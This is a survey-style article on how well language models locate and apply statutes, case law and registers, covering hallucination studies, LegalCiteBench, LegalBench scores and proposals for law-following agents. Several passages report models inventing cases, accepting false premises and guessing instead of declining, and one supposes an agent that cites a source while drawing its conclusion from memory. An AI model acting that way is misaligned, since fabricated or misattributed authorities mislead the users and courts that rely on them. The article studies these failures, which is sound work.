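# How accurately language models locate and apply statutes, case law and public records

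## What it takes to find and apply the law

Large language models learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, and people now ask them legal questions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists court decisions, legislation, patents and treatises among the training texts. An answer about a tenant's deposit or a criminal appeal usually includes section numbers, case names and dates, presented much as a lawyer would present them. Legislatures and courts publish and number their texts, so a reader can check most of those references. Researchers want to know how often models find the right text, understand it and apply it properly, and whether a model that gets this right is using the text or mainly reproducing how legal writing looks.

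### Kinds of legal source

Lawyers call any source they can cite for a proposition an *authority*. The most familiar kind is the statute, a law passed by a legislature. Codes arrange statutes by subject and number them, so "42 U.S.C. § 1983" refers to section 1983 of title 42 of the United States Code. Government agencies use powers given to them by statute to write regulations, which fill in the detail. Courts must follow both statutes and regulations, according to the American Association of Law Libraries' *How to Research a Legal Problem* (2014), a guide for people without legal training.

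In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges' written opinions are authorities too. A court's decision on a question is a precedent, which gives later courts a reason to decide that question the same way. Some precedents are binding, while others are only persuasive. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) gives the American rule that a court must follow the higher courts that cover its territory. A federal trial court in North Carolina must therefore follow the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. It may find a decision of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, persuasive, but it doesn't have to follow it. Appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have a good reason not to. A court's name doesn't reliably indicate its rank, since New York's Court of Appeals is the state's highest court and Virginia's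 is an intermediate one.

Official registers record facts such as who owns a piece of land or who runs a company, and some entries have legal force themselves. Under section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, which applies in England and Wales, entering a person in the register as proprietor gives them the legal estate even if they would not otherwise have had it. The official notes to *Part 6* of the Act give the example of a forged transfer, where legal title passes to the person on the register once the registrar has acted on the transfer. The rule does not apply if the transaction still has another registration requirement to meet. Finding out who holds legal title after a forged transfer therefore requires checking the register, because a plausible account of the sale could point to the wrong person.

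### One citation taken apart

*Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984), is the Supreme Court's leading decision on what a criminal defendant must show to overturn a conviction or sentence because of a lawyer's poor work. Strickland was the superintendent of Florida State Prison, and Washington was a prisoner whom a Florida judge had sentenced to death.

The rest of the citation tells readers where to find the opinion. The Library of Congress' *United States Reports (Official opinions of the U.S. Supreme Court)* explains the format: the first number is the volume, "U.S." stands for the United States Reports, the second number is the page on which the case begins, and the year is when the case was decided. *Strickland* therefore begins on page 668 of volume 466. H2O's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), part of a collection of open casebooks, also lists "parallel citations" to the same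 opinion in other printed series, 104 S. Ct. 2052 and 80 L. Ed. 2d 674, and the Court's docket number, 82-1554.

Even official catalogues sometimes contain errors. The automatically generated reference on the Library's page for *Strickland v. Washington* gives the year as 1983, apparently because the volume belongs to the Court's October Term 1983, but the Court decided the case on May 14, 1984. The page warns that such references may contain errors.

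The regular format makes a citation easy to check but just as easy to invent, because any volume number followed by "U.S." and a page number looks right.

### Four steps and their errors

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes legal research as identifying the controlling authority, verifying that it is still valid, reconciling statutes with cases and writing an answer based on them. Dividing the work into four steps helps in judging models, because a different kind of error occurs at each step.

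The first step is to **find the authority**. This is difficult because court reports are not arranged by subject and have no index of their own, so human researchers work from digests, encyclopedias and the footnotes of other cases. Both researchers and models can miss the decision that controls the question. A model can also produce a *fabricated authority*, which is a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for including these in filings.

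Next the researcher has to **confirm that the authority is in force and binding**. A citation can be correct even if the case has been overruled. The Library of Congress illustrates its citation format with *Chevron*, 467 U.S. 837, and the law librarians illustrate theirs with 410 U.S. 113, the citation for *Roe v. Wade*. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 and *Chevron* in 2024. Both citations still lead to the right page, but a lawyer who relied on either case as current law would be wrong. Lawyers guard against this with citators, databases that list what later courts and legislatures have done to a case or statute.

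Researchers must also find a statute's *governing version*, the text that applies to the events in question, which may not be the newest. The British government's legislation website can show section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* as it stood on September 15, 2005, but it carries a warning that its revised texts may not be fully up to date. The site also includes provisions that have not yet come into force, described as "prospective" in its *data reuse documentation*. A researcher can therefore mistakenly rely on a rule that is no longer or not yet in force.

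The third step is to **read what the authority contains**. The typical error here is the *unsupported citation*, a reference to a real source that does not back the claim. Under *Strickland*, as reproduced in the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the lawyer's performance must have fallen below an objective standard of reasonableness, and there must be a reasonable probability that competent work would have changed the result. Citing the case for the idea that any serious mistake earns a new trial would be an unsupported citation. A subtler error is to quote the wrong test from the opinion. Before giving its own test, the Court described at length the court of appeals' test, which required the defendant to show "actual and substantial disadvantage" to the defence. A reader who presents that phrase as the Court's test quotes the opinion accurately but states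 a rule that the Supreme Court did not adopt.

The last step is **applying the rule to the facts**, where the error is drawing a wrong conclusion from the right rule. Washington's lawyer had not requested a psychiatric examination or looked for character witnesses. The Court had to decide whether those choices were unreasonable and whether better evidence might have led to a different sentence, given three murders and a confession. It answered no to both. A year later, in *Hill v. Lockhart* (Justia publishes a summary), the Court applied the test to guilty pleas. The second part of the test became whether there was a reasonable probability that, with competent advice, the defendant would have refused to plead guilty and insisted on a trial. That wording could not have been copied from *Strickland*. Application is also the hardest step to grade, because two competent lawyers may disagree about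 it.

An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong rule, carries through to every later step. A test that gives the model the relevant rule, as many LegalBench tasks do, therefore cannot measure how well it both finds and applies the law.

### Three ways for a model to answer

In *closed-book* answering the model relies on what it learned in training, with no documents and no search. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write an entire encyclopedia this way, and one of the articles, LLMpedia's *Strickland v. Washington*, is by OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini. It reads smoothly. Set beside the published opinion, it comes out like this:

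| Detail | GPT-5-mini, from memory | Published opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 466 U.S. 668 | 466 U.S. 668 |
| Rule | Deficient performance, plus a reasonable probability of a different result | The same |
| Date of decision | June 21, 1984 | May 14, 1984 |
| Author | William Rehnquist | Sandra Day O'Connor |
| Place of the prosecution | Washington, D.C. | Florida |
| Conviction | After a trial | On a guilty plea to all charges |

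In its article on *Strickland*, the model seems to have mistaken the defendant's surname for the place of trial, a false claim rather than an omission. One article is not enough to estimate an error rate. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a follow-up to the project, checked individual claims in a sample from about 1.3 million such articles and described the main failure as "silence, not error".

In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents, picks out passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model, which then writes its answer. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model no longer has to recall the law, but its answer now depends on the collection and the search. If the software fetches a repealed section, the model may interpret it correctly and still give bad advice.

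A *research agent* is a model that runs its own searches, opens documents and decides when it has enough to answer. Drozdov and colleagues gave each model up to three hours per question and tools to search the web, search court opinions in the CourtListener database, read web pages and ask questions about documents it had saved. They also ran the same models without tools. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the thirteen they tested, gave fully correct answers to 42.9% of 413 questions with the tools and 8.7% without them. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it had tools.

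### How researchers keep score

Suppose 5 of the 20 court decisions in a collection are relevant to a question. A model selects 4 decisions, 3 of which are relevant.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that the model sorted correctly. It rightly picked 3 and rightly left out 14, so accuracy is 17/20, or 85%.
- *Precision* is the share of its picks that were relevant: 3/4, or 75%.
- *Recall* is the share of the relevant decisions that it found: 3/5, or 60%.
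- *F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 67%.

Accuracy can overstate how well a program finds relevant decisions. If 15 of 20 decisions are irrelevant, a program that selects none of the 20 scores 75% for accuracy, even though its recall is zero. In question-and-answer tests, accuracy is simply the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

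Long answers need a different measure. Suppose the model then answers ten questions, and graders set five criteria for each. It meets all five on four questions and four of the five on the other six, so it meets 44 of 50 criteria, or 88%. Its *all-pass score*, the share of answers that meet every required criterion, is 40%. Drozdov and colleagues use this as their main measure and also fail any answer that contains an invalid link to a source. They report partial credit separately as "weighted pass", which gives more weight to the most important criteria.

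All-pass scores fall quickly as the number of criteria grows. If a model had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, it would meet all nine only 63% of the time. Such a harsh measure is defensible because a missed exception can reverse the advice. Used alone, though, it may understate how useful a nearly complete answer is to a lawyer who checks the work.

### Reference or imitation

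There are two broad accounts of what a model is doing when it produces a legal answer, and they lead to different predictions.

Under the *reference hypothesis*, the model consults the law. Its answer changes when the rule in the text changes, but not when only the phrasing does. It cites only documents it has read, and it reports when it cannot find a source.

According to the *imitation hypothesis*, a model has learned the form of a legal answer and fills it with whatever usually appears there, so the answer is equally well formed whether or not any text supports it. On this view, if a famous statute is rewritten, the model will tend to give the old rule, and if it is asked for a case on a point that no court has decided, it will tend to supply one. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, takes a strong version of this view, describing models as "word calculators"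 that work with the distribution of words and have no access to verified facts. But it also says that models must absorb some knowledge in the process, and that they are most likely to reproduce patterns that are common in their training text.

That last point fits the *Strickland* article fairly well. Judges constantly repeat the citation and the two-part test in later opinions (*Hill v. Lockhart* has both in a single sentence), and they have much less reason to mention that Washington pleaded guilty in Florida. But a law student who half remembers the case might make similar mistakes, and those mistakes wouldn't show that the student was only imitating. Both hypotheses predict correct answers on famous, unaltered law, so a high score there is little help in deciding between them. It is even less help if the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

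The more useful evidence comes from situations where the familiar answer and the text in front of the model disagree. In an *altered-law test*, researchers change a rule, the facts or the wording and check whether the answer changes as it should. These results still need careful interpretation. An error does not prove imitation, because careful readers also misread things. A model can learn to produce the phrase "I could not find a source". An agent may also open a document, cite it correctly and still take its conclusion from memory.

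One hypothesis need not hold for everything a model does. The same model might follow a statute closely when given the text and invent a case when not given it. If so, the useful question is which tasks produce which behaviour.

### Law-following AI

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on how well models can find and apply the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. An agent can only do this if it can tell that an order is illegal, so they call automated legal reasoning a "crucial ingredient". The abilities they list are finding the applicable laws, reasoning about them, tracking changes, and consulting lawyers in hard cases, which are close to the four steps. They do not claim that the models of 2025 were good enough, but are counting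 on further improvement. They concede that the proposal would lose much of its appeal if agents had to ask a human lawyer every time. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction, to query as they work. In a small trial of a related idea, reported in *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) showed models articles of the French Penal Code and had them criticise and revise their own replies to hostile prompts. The share of harmful replies fell by 52 to 59 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen the articles by hand, so the models only had to read and apply them. An agent acting on its own would have to do all four steps, and if it was merely imitating the form of legal reasoning, it could write a fluent justification for an illegal act as easily as for a lawful one.

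## Tests of what models recall from memory

Fabricated authorities are most likely to appear when a model answers closed-book, and the reason lies in how it writes.

### How a model arrives at a case that does not exist

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one, usually a likely one. Many training documents follow "as the Supreme Court held in *Strickland v. Washington*," with 466 U.S. 668, so those tokens get nearly all the probability and the model produces the correct citation.

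Now suppose the sentence calls for a case on a narrow point that few courts have discussed.

1. The training text has taught the model that a case name belongs here and that it has the form "somebody v. somebody". No particular name stands out, so the model picks plausible parties.
2. The surrounding text makes one kind of court likely, and with it a series of reports. For a federal court of appeals that might be F.3d, the third series of the *Federal Reporter*.
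3. The model adds a volume number of about the right size and a page number.
4. It then writes a holding that suits the name, the court and the argument, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

When a model writes a citation from memory, each word or number is plausible given the ones before it, but the combination may never have appeared anywhere, and no step checks it against a list of real cases. The result can look like *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262, a fake case that Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) invented for an experiment in *Large Legal Fictions*.

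*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains mathematically why language models are especially prone to errors about rare facts. It covers "arbitrary" facts, such as a person's birthday or the page on which a case begins, which can't be worked out from other facts. It assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that about 20% of the statements it gives a 20% probability are true. Such a model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

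The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If someone reads 1,000 mentions of cases, and 200 of them are of cases that appear only once, then about one in five of the next mentions will probably be of a new case. A model that predicts legal text well therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to cases it hasn't seen. Their names and numbers weren't in its training text, so it spreads that 20% over made-up ones, most of which don't exist. The problem rarely arises for facts that are repeated often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong.

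The theorem gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, and the 2023 paper mentions references to books and articles as examples. Later opinions repeat the citations of many cases, so errors about those cases need another explanation. One is that the model isn't good enough to store them all. Another, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* stresses, is that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model will score higher on average by guessing, even with only a 10% chance of being right.

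### Early evidence from 2023 models

Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic test of legal recall. They drew 5,000 published cases at random from each of three levels of the federal courts: the district courts, where trials take place, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. In more than 800,000 queries, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2 fourteen kinds of question about these cases. The easiest were whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Others required a quotation or the year the Supreme Court overruled the case. The hardest were what the case held and whether two cases agree.

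Databases held the answers to nine of the fourteen tasks. For the other five, the researchers asked each question twice, at a setting that lets a model's answers vary, and used GPT-4 to check for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the check misses mistakes that a model repeats. The method therefore gives only a minimum error rate, which was 60% for GPT-4 on the central holdings of Supreme Court cases.

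On the questions with known answers, GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. GPT-3.5 came between them at 69%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an overview for lawyers. These averages treat a refusal as "not a hallucination", so a low rate can reflect either knowledge or caution. Dahl and colleagues also published the refusal rates, and subtracting both figures from 100 shows how often a model was right. These are the percentages for the question "What is the citation for this case?", asked with three worked examples:

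| Court | GPT-4: wrong / declined / right | GPT-3.5: wrong / declined / right | Llama 2: wrong / declined / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9 / 17.5 / 13.6 | 64.1 / 0.2 / 35.7 | 95.3 / 0 / 4.7 |
| Courts of appeals | 46.8 / 52.7 / 0.5 | 92.0 / 0.6 / 7.4 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| District courts | 27.0 / 72.9 / 0.1 | 94.2 / 5.4 / 0.4 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

GPT-4 recalled almost none of the citations for district court cases, but its error rate was lowest there because it declined to give most of them. It declined most often where it recalled least, which suggests that it had some information about the limits of its memory. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-3.5.

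Tests of whether a case exists can be similarly misleading, and the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't show much knowledge of which cases are real. GPT-3.5 rarely denied that a real case existed, but it also accepted between 66% and 97% of invented cases, depending on the court. GPT-4 accepted at most 7% of invented cases, but when asked without examples it denied the existence of roughly a fifth of the real ones.

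The models generally made fewer errors on more prominent courts and cases. All of them did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, the error rates of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 fell sharply for the top tenth of cases ranked by position in the citation network. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worse on the oldest and newest. LLRX reports that *Place Matters*, a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues, found a similar pattern across cities, with error rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney on the same legal scenarios. The D.C. Circuit was an exception. Lawyers generally regard it as the most influential of the courts of appeals, but Dahl and colleagues found that it had the worst results among them.

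Some of the errors look like fairly pure imitation. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few justices far too often, and Llama 2 especially favored Joseph Story. When asked what year the Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Llama 2 accepted it only 3% of the time, but often because it denied that real cases and justices existed.

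### LegalCiteBench

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 later models on naming the authorities for an argument, a task closer to legal research. Three commercial models summarised 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade and turned the summaries into questions a lawyer might ask. The answers came from the opinions themselves. In one example, a New Jersey lawyer wants cases to cite for a client who was a passenger in a car that the police searched without a warrant. The correct answer is the list of cases that the New Jersey court cited in the original opinion.

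The benchmark has 23,646 items in five tasks, with scores out of 100:

| Task | Items | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the authorities that the opinion cited | 4,899 | 6.80 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Complete the list, given two to four of them | 4,899 | 6.35 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Find and correct an error in a citation | 5,474 | 75.59 | SaulLM-54B |
| Name the case that matches an anonymous set of facts | 1,997 | 74.00 | GPT-5-mini |
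| Say whether a cited case is the right one, and correct it if not | 6,377 | 96.07 | Mistral-7B |

Size helped only a little with the first task. Llama 3.1 scored 1.47 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 3.82 with 70 billion. SaulLM-54B, a model built for law, also scored low, at 3.77, despite extra training on legal text.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking an authority than at producing one. That is probably true, but their scoring exaggerates the difference. In the published example of the last task, the model is told what the Utah Supreme Court decided in the *Womack* estate case and must judge whether a Kansas case is the right citation for it. It can answer by comparing the two names, without remembering either case. This would explain how a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 91 on that task and 0.06 at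 listing authorities.

In the test of matching facts to a case, a wrong case still earns two points out of five, so a model that always named the wrong case would score 40 out of 100. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. In the test of spotting citation errors, a model that always answered "no error" would score 60 if half the paragraphs contained an error, and only SaulLM-54B scored higher.

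### The Misleading Answer Rate

Chen and colleagues also measured what models do when they fail. Their *Misleading Answer Rate*, or MAR, covers the two listing tasks and the task of matching facts to a case:

MAR = (answers scoring 40 or less that name a specific case or citation) / (all answers scoring 40 or less)

Suppose a model answers ten questions and two answers score above 40. Of the other eight, seven name cases and one states that the model cannot identify any. The MAR is 7/8, or 87.5%. Because the MAR excludes answers that scored above 40, a model that failed only once, by naming a wrong case, would have a MAR of 100%. In the benchmark, 20 of the 21 models had MARs above 94%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, at 89.24%.

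These rates can include lists that are correct but incomplete, so they are not rates of fabrication. The listing tasks are scored by the F1 between the model's list and the court's. If an opinion cites 13 cases and a model names three of them and nothing else, precision is 100%, recall is 3/13 and F1 is 37.5, which is low enough to count as misleading.

A relevant case also counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. The New Jersey lawyer could reasonably cite *Brendlin v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that a passenger may challenge the legality of a traffic stop, but naming it would lower the score unless the New Jersey opinion also cited it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the general point that the coverage of the reference collection determines the reported hallucination rate.

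Chen and colleagues knew of this problem and had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into four groups: authorities that do not exist or that nobody could verify, faulty citations to real authorities, real but irrelevant authorities, and real authorities that might be relevant. They don't report the number in each group, so readers can't tell how much of the MAR is fabrication. The low scores are therefore good evidence that models cannot reconstruct a particular court's list from memory, but weaker evidence that they invent cases.

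Other choices also lowered the scores. The instructions told models to list the relevant cases directly, so a model that followed them was unlikely to decline to answer. Answers were generally limited to 400 tokens, which is enough for a list but may have cut off models that write out their reasoning first. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the choice of grader seems to affect scores a great deal. Qwen3-14B scored 2.5 and 6.3 out of 100 on the listing tasks with GPT-4o-mini as grader, but only about 0.1 when Qwen3-32B graded its answers to the same questions. The evaluation included none of the strongest models of 2026, but stronger models still have difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly without tools in *Legal Research Bench*.

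### When models choose what to cite

Models make far fewer mistakes when they draft a document and can choose which cases to cite. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. About 25% of citations were false for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, but the figure rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers counted only cases that do not exist and names that do not match the citation. The true error rates are higher because some real cases do not support the claims they are cited for.

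The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case they cited had more than 500 later citations. For the GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases but had the lowest error rate, so obscurity alone cannot explain the later rise in errors.

With statutes, by contrast, models usually err by citing a real provision that does not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations to legal provisions by 15 models and found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% contained this error, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. A reader who checks only whether the provision exists would miss nearly all the errors. Invented provisions are probably rare because legislatures number provisions in sequence, so a guessed number usually belongs to a real one. Accuracy ranged from 90.3%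 for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. A model graded the citations, but its verdicts on wrong or invented ones agreed with those of a three-person legal team 91% of the time.

Thai law seems harder. In *NitiBench+* (2026), one group of models scored between 0.95 and 3.92 out of ten when answering from memory. Only five models recalled some of the statutes, and the best, a DeepSeek model, reached an F1 of 0.33 against the sections the courts cited. Further training on Thai material added little knowledge of the law, much as legal training did little to improve SaulLM's recall of American cases.

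### Declining to answer

Chen and colleagues told three small models not to guess if they were uncertain of the exact citation, but to state that they could not verify it. The MAR fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. The instruction made two of the models more cautious, but correct answers stayed close to zero because it could not supply citations the models didn't know.

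*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests whether models choose "none of these" when every holding on offer is wrong. It uses CaseHOLD, in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the missing description of a cited case's holding from five candidates. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in many of those items, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. The six were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so larger ones might do better.

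Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the other items, while the text-generating models did so in fewer than 8%. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more items to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false citation is than an unnecessary check, which Demir did not know to have been measured for legal research.

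The strongest models have become much better at declining to answer, at least on general knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 6,000 closed-book questions in six fields, including law, and told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Its hallucination rate, which resembles the MAR, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% at its high reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26%. The same Haiku model had a MAR of 98% in LegalCiteBench, which told models to list cases. The questions were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that LegalCiteBench's results partly reflect its instructions.

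In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers correct, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and gave incomplete answers or refusals for the rest. A model that only imitated the form of an answer would not leave so many questions open. But these scores combine all six fields, and a model that rarely hallucinates about medicine or software may do so more often about case citations.

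## Benchmarks that supply the law: LegalBench and its successors

Many legal benchmarks give the model the text it needs, so it can do well without remembering any cases. The best known is *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a set of 162 tasks. Testers have run it on models from GPT-3.5 to those of late 2026, so it is a useful record of progress in reading legal text.

### Who wrote the tasks

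LegalBench has 40 authors, including law professors, practising lawyers and computer scientists. They thought earlier benchmarks treated "legal reasoning" as a single skill, and they wanted lawyers to decide what to test. In August 2022 they invited contributions. A month later, in the first *LegalBench* paper, Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) presented 44 initial tasks and repeated the invitation.

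LegalBench's 162 tasks come from 36 sources. Some are public datasets that the team reformatted. Others are previously unreleased datasets that legal scholars had labelled by hand for their own research. Contributors created the rest for the project, and the organisers checked submissions for legal correctness.

Guha and colleagues sorted the tasks using a scheme that American lawyers call IRAC: spot the *issue*, state the *rule*, *apply* it to the facts and reach a *conclusion*. They added one category for interpreting documents and another for understanding legal arguments. Interpretation has 118 tasks, mostly about contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies, while rule recall has only five.

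### Recalling a rule and applying one

One recall question asks for the four requirements that the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set for certifying a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many. The expected answer is numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy. The prompt doesn't include the rule, so the model has to answer from memory.

In another task, the prompt supplies the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs sales of goods, meaning movable things such as cars and books, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. The model is then told that Alice has agreed to sell Bob her bike for $50 and has to name the body of law that governs the contract, which is the UCC.

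In a typical interpretation task, the model reads a contract clause that lets one company access another's information system and retrieve its files. The model has to decide whether the clause gives the first company a right to audit the second, and the correct answer is yes.

Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 112 have only two possible answers. For most tasks, a program compares the model's answers with the answer key and calculates *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on each type of answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether each of 100 contract clauses contains an audit right, and 90 do not. A model that always answers "no" has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on the "no" clauses and 0% on the "yes" clauses.

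Twelve tasks, including the one about the bike, count twice in the results. A program marks the conclusion, and a person with legal training separately marks an explanation for correctness and analysis. The explanation "The UCC governs the contract because a bike is a good" meets both criteria. An explanation that doesn't mention that a bike is a good can still be correct, but it contains no analysis.

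Marking the explanations revealed some right answers with wrong reasons. In one example, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can hear this kind of case only if the parties come from different states and the claim is for more than $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly concluded that the court could not hear the case because the sum was too small. But it also wrote that the parties failed the first test because they came from different states, which is the opposite of the rule. A program that marks only the conclusion gives this answer full marks. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German exam cases, describes this kind of marking as a common weakness of earlier legal benchmarks.

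### Scores in 2023

These were the average scores of the three commercial models that Guha and colleagues tested:

| Category | Tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting issues | 17 | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Recalling rules | 5 | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Conclusion under a rule | 12 | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Explanation: correct | same 12 | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Explanation: contains analysis | same 12 | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
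| Interpretation | 118 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Understanding arguments | 10 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

All three models did far better at reaching conclusions than at recalling rules, by 31 points in GPT-4's case. This fits the closed-book results, in which models often lacked the authority they needed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two categories cover different subjects and use different kinds of question. GPT-3.5 also scored almost 20 points lower for correct explanations than for correct conclusions, so the case of Sophia and Ava was probably not rare.

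Many of the 17 smaller models scored close to 50 at spotting legal issues, about what they would get by giving the same answer every time. One version of the open model Vicuna scored 3.9, worse than guessing, because it often produced blanks or stray characters instead of "yes" or "no". So a low score can reflect trouble with the answer format as well as with the law.

### The leaderboard in October 2026

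The testing company Vals AI ranks 151 model versions on its *LegalBench* page. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The ranking does not include GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-3.5 scored 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.46%, a gain about twice as large as the gain from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Fable 5.

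The leading models now have very similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found the top 15 within about four points of each other in early 2026 and described them as hard to tell apart. By October they were within 2.4 points. LegalBench has roughly 91,000 examples, so if Vals AI used them all and weighted them equally, Fable 5 answered about 46 more correctly than Fable 5.1. GLM Legal ranks 15th with 86.23%, and its output costs 1/200 as much as Fable 5's. For a law firm choosing between those two, price probably matters more than the two-point difference in score.

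Letting a model reason at length before it answers often makes little difference to its score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.60% with extra reasoning and 82.84% without, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it. DeepSeek V3.2, however, gained ten points. The generally small differences are to be expected from a benchmark that mostly requires careful reading of a short passage.

### What a score near 88% means

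On a question with two possible answers, a model that knew 76% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88%. Weaknesses in small categories also have little effect on the average. If every task has the same weight, a model could get every question in the five recall tasks wrong and still score 97%.

LegalBench covers only part of legal research. Guha and colleagues kept the texts short because most models in 2022 could read only a few pages at once. They also chose questions with one clear answer, mostly about American law. The model rarely has to find the governing rule or check whether it is still in force. In the task closest to such a check, the model reads a sentence from a court opinion and decides whether the sentence overrules an earlier case, but a lawyer has the harder job of finding out whether any court has written such a sentence.

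A model's rank on LegalBench is a poor guide to whether it is the best at legal research. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks 53rd on LegalBench, with a score of 83.57%, but it came first on *Legal Research Bench*, where models also have to find the law. Even with search tools, fewer than half of its answers on that benchmark were fully correct. *Legal Research Bench* also uses a stricter measure, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

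Contamination may have raised some scores. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that commercial models might already have trained on some of the tasks, and later models have had more opportunity to do so. The leaderboard can't show how much this raised scores. Even without contamination, a correct answer about the bike wouldn't show that the model had used the rule in the prompt, because it could have learned the same rule in training.

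Errors in the answer key could have the opposite effect. Vals AI publishes one debatable example, a question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe "notice requirements". The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model gave Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, as the main source and added that Rule 4 covers the summons and complaint. Vals AI marked this wrong, although the question doesn't specify the first notice. The key can also go out of date. One recall task asks about citizenship requirements in different countries, and a model could lose points for an answer that reflects a recent reform.

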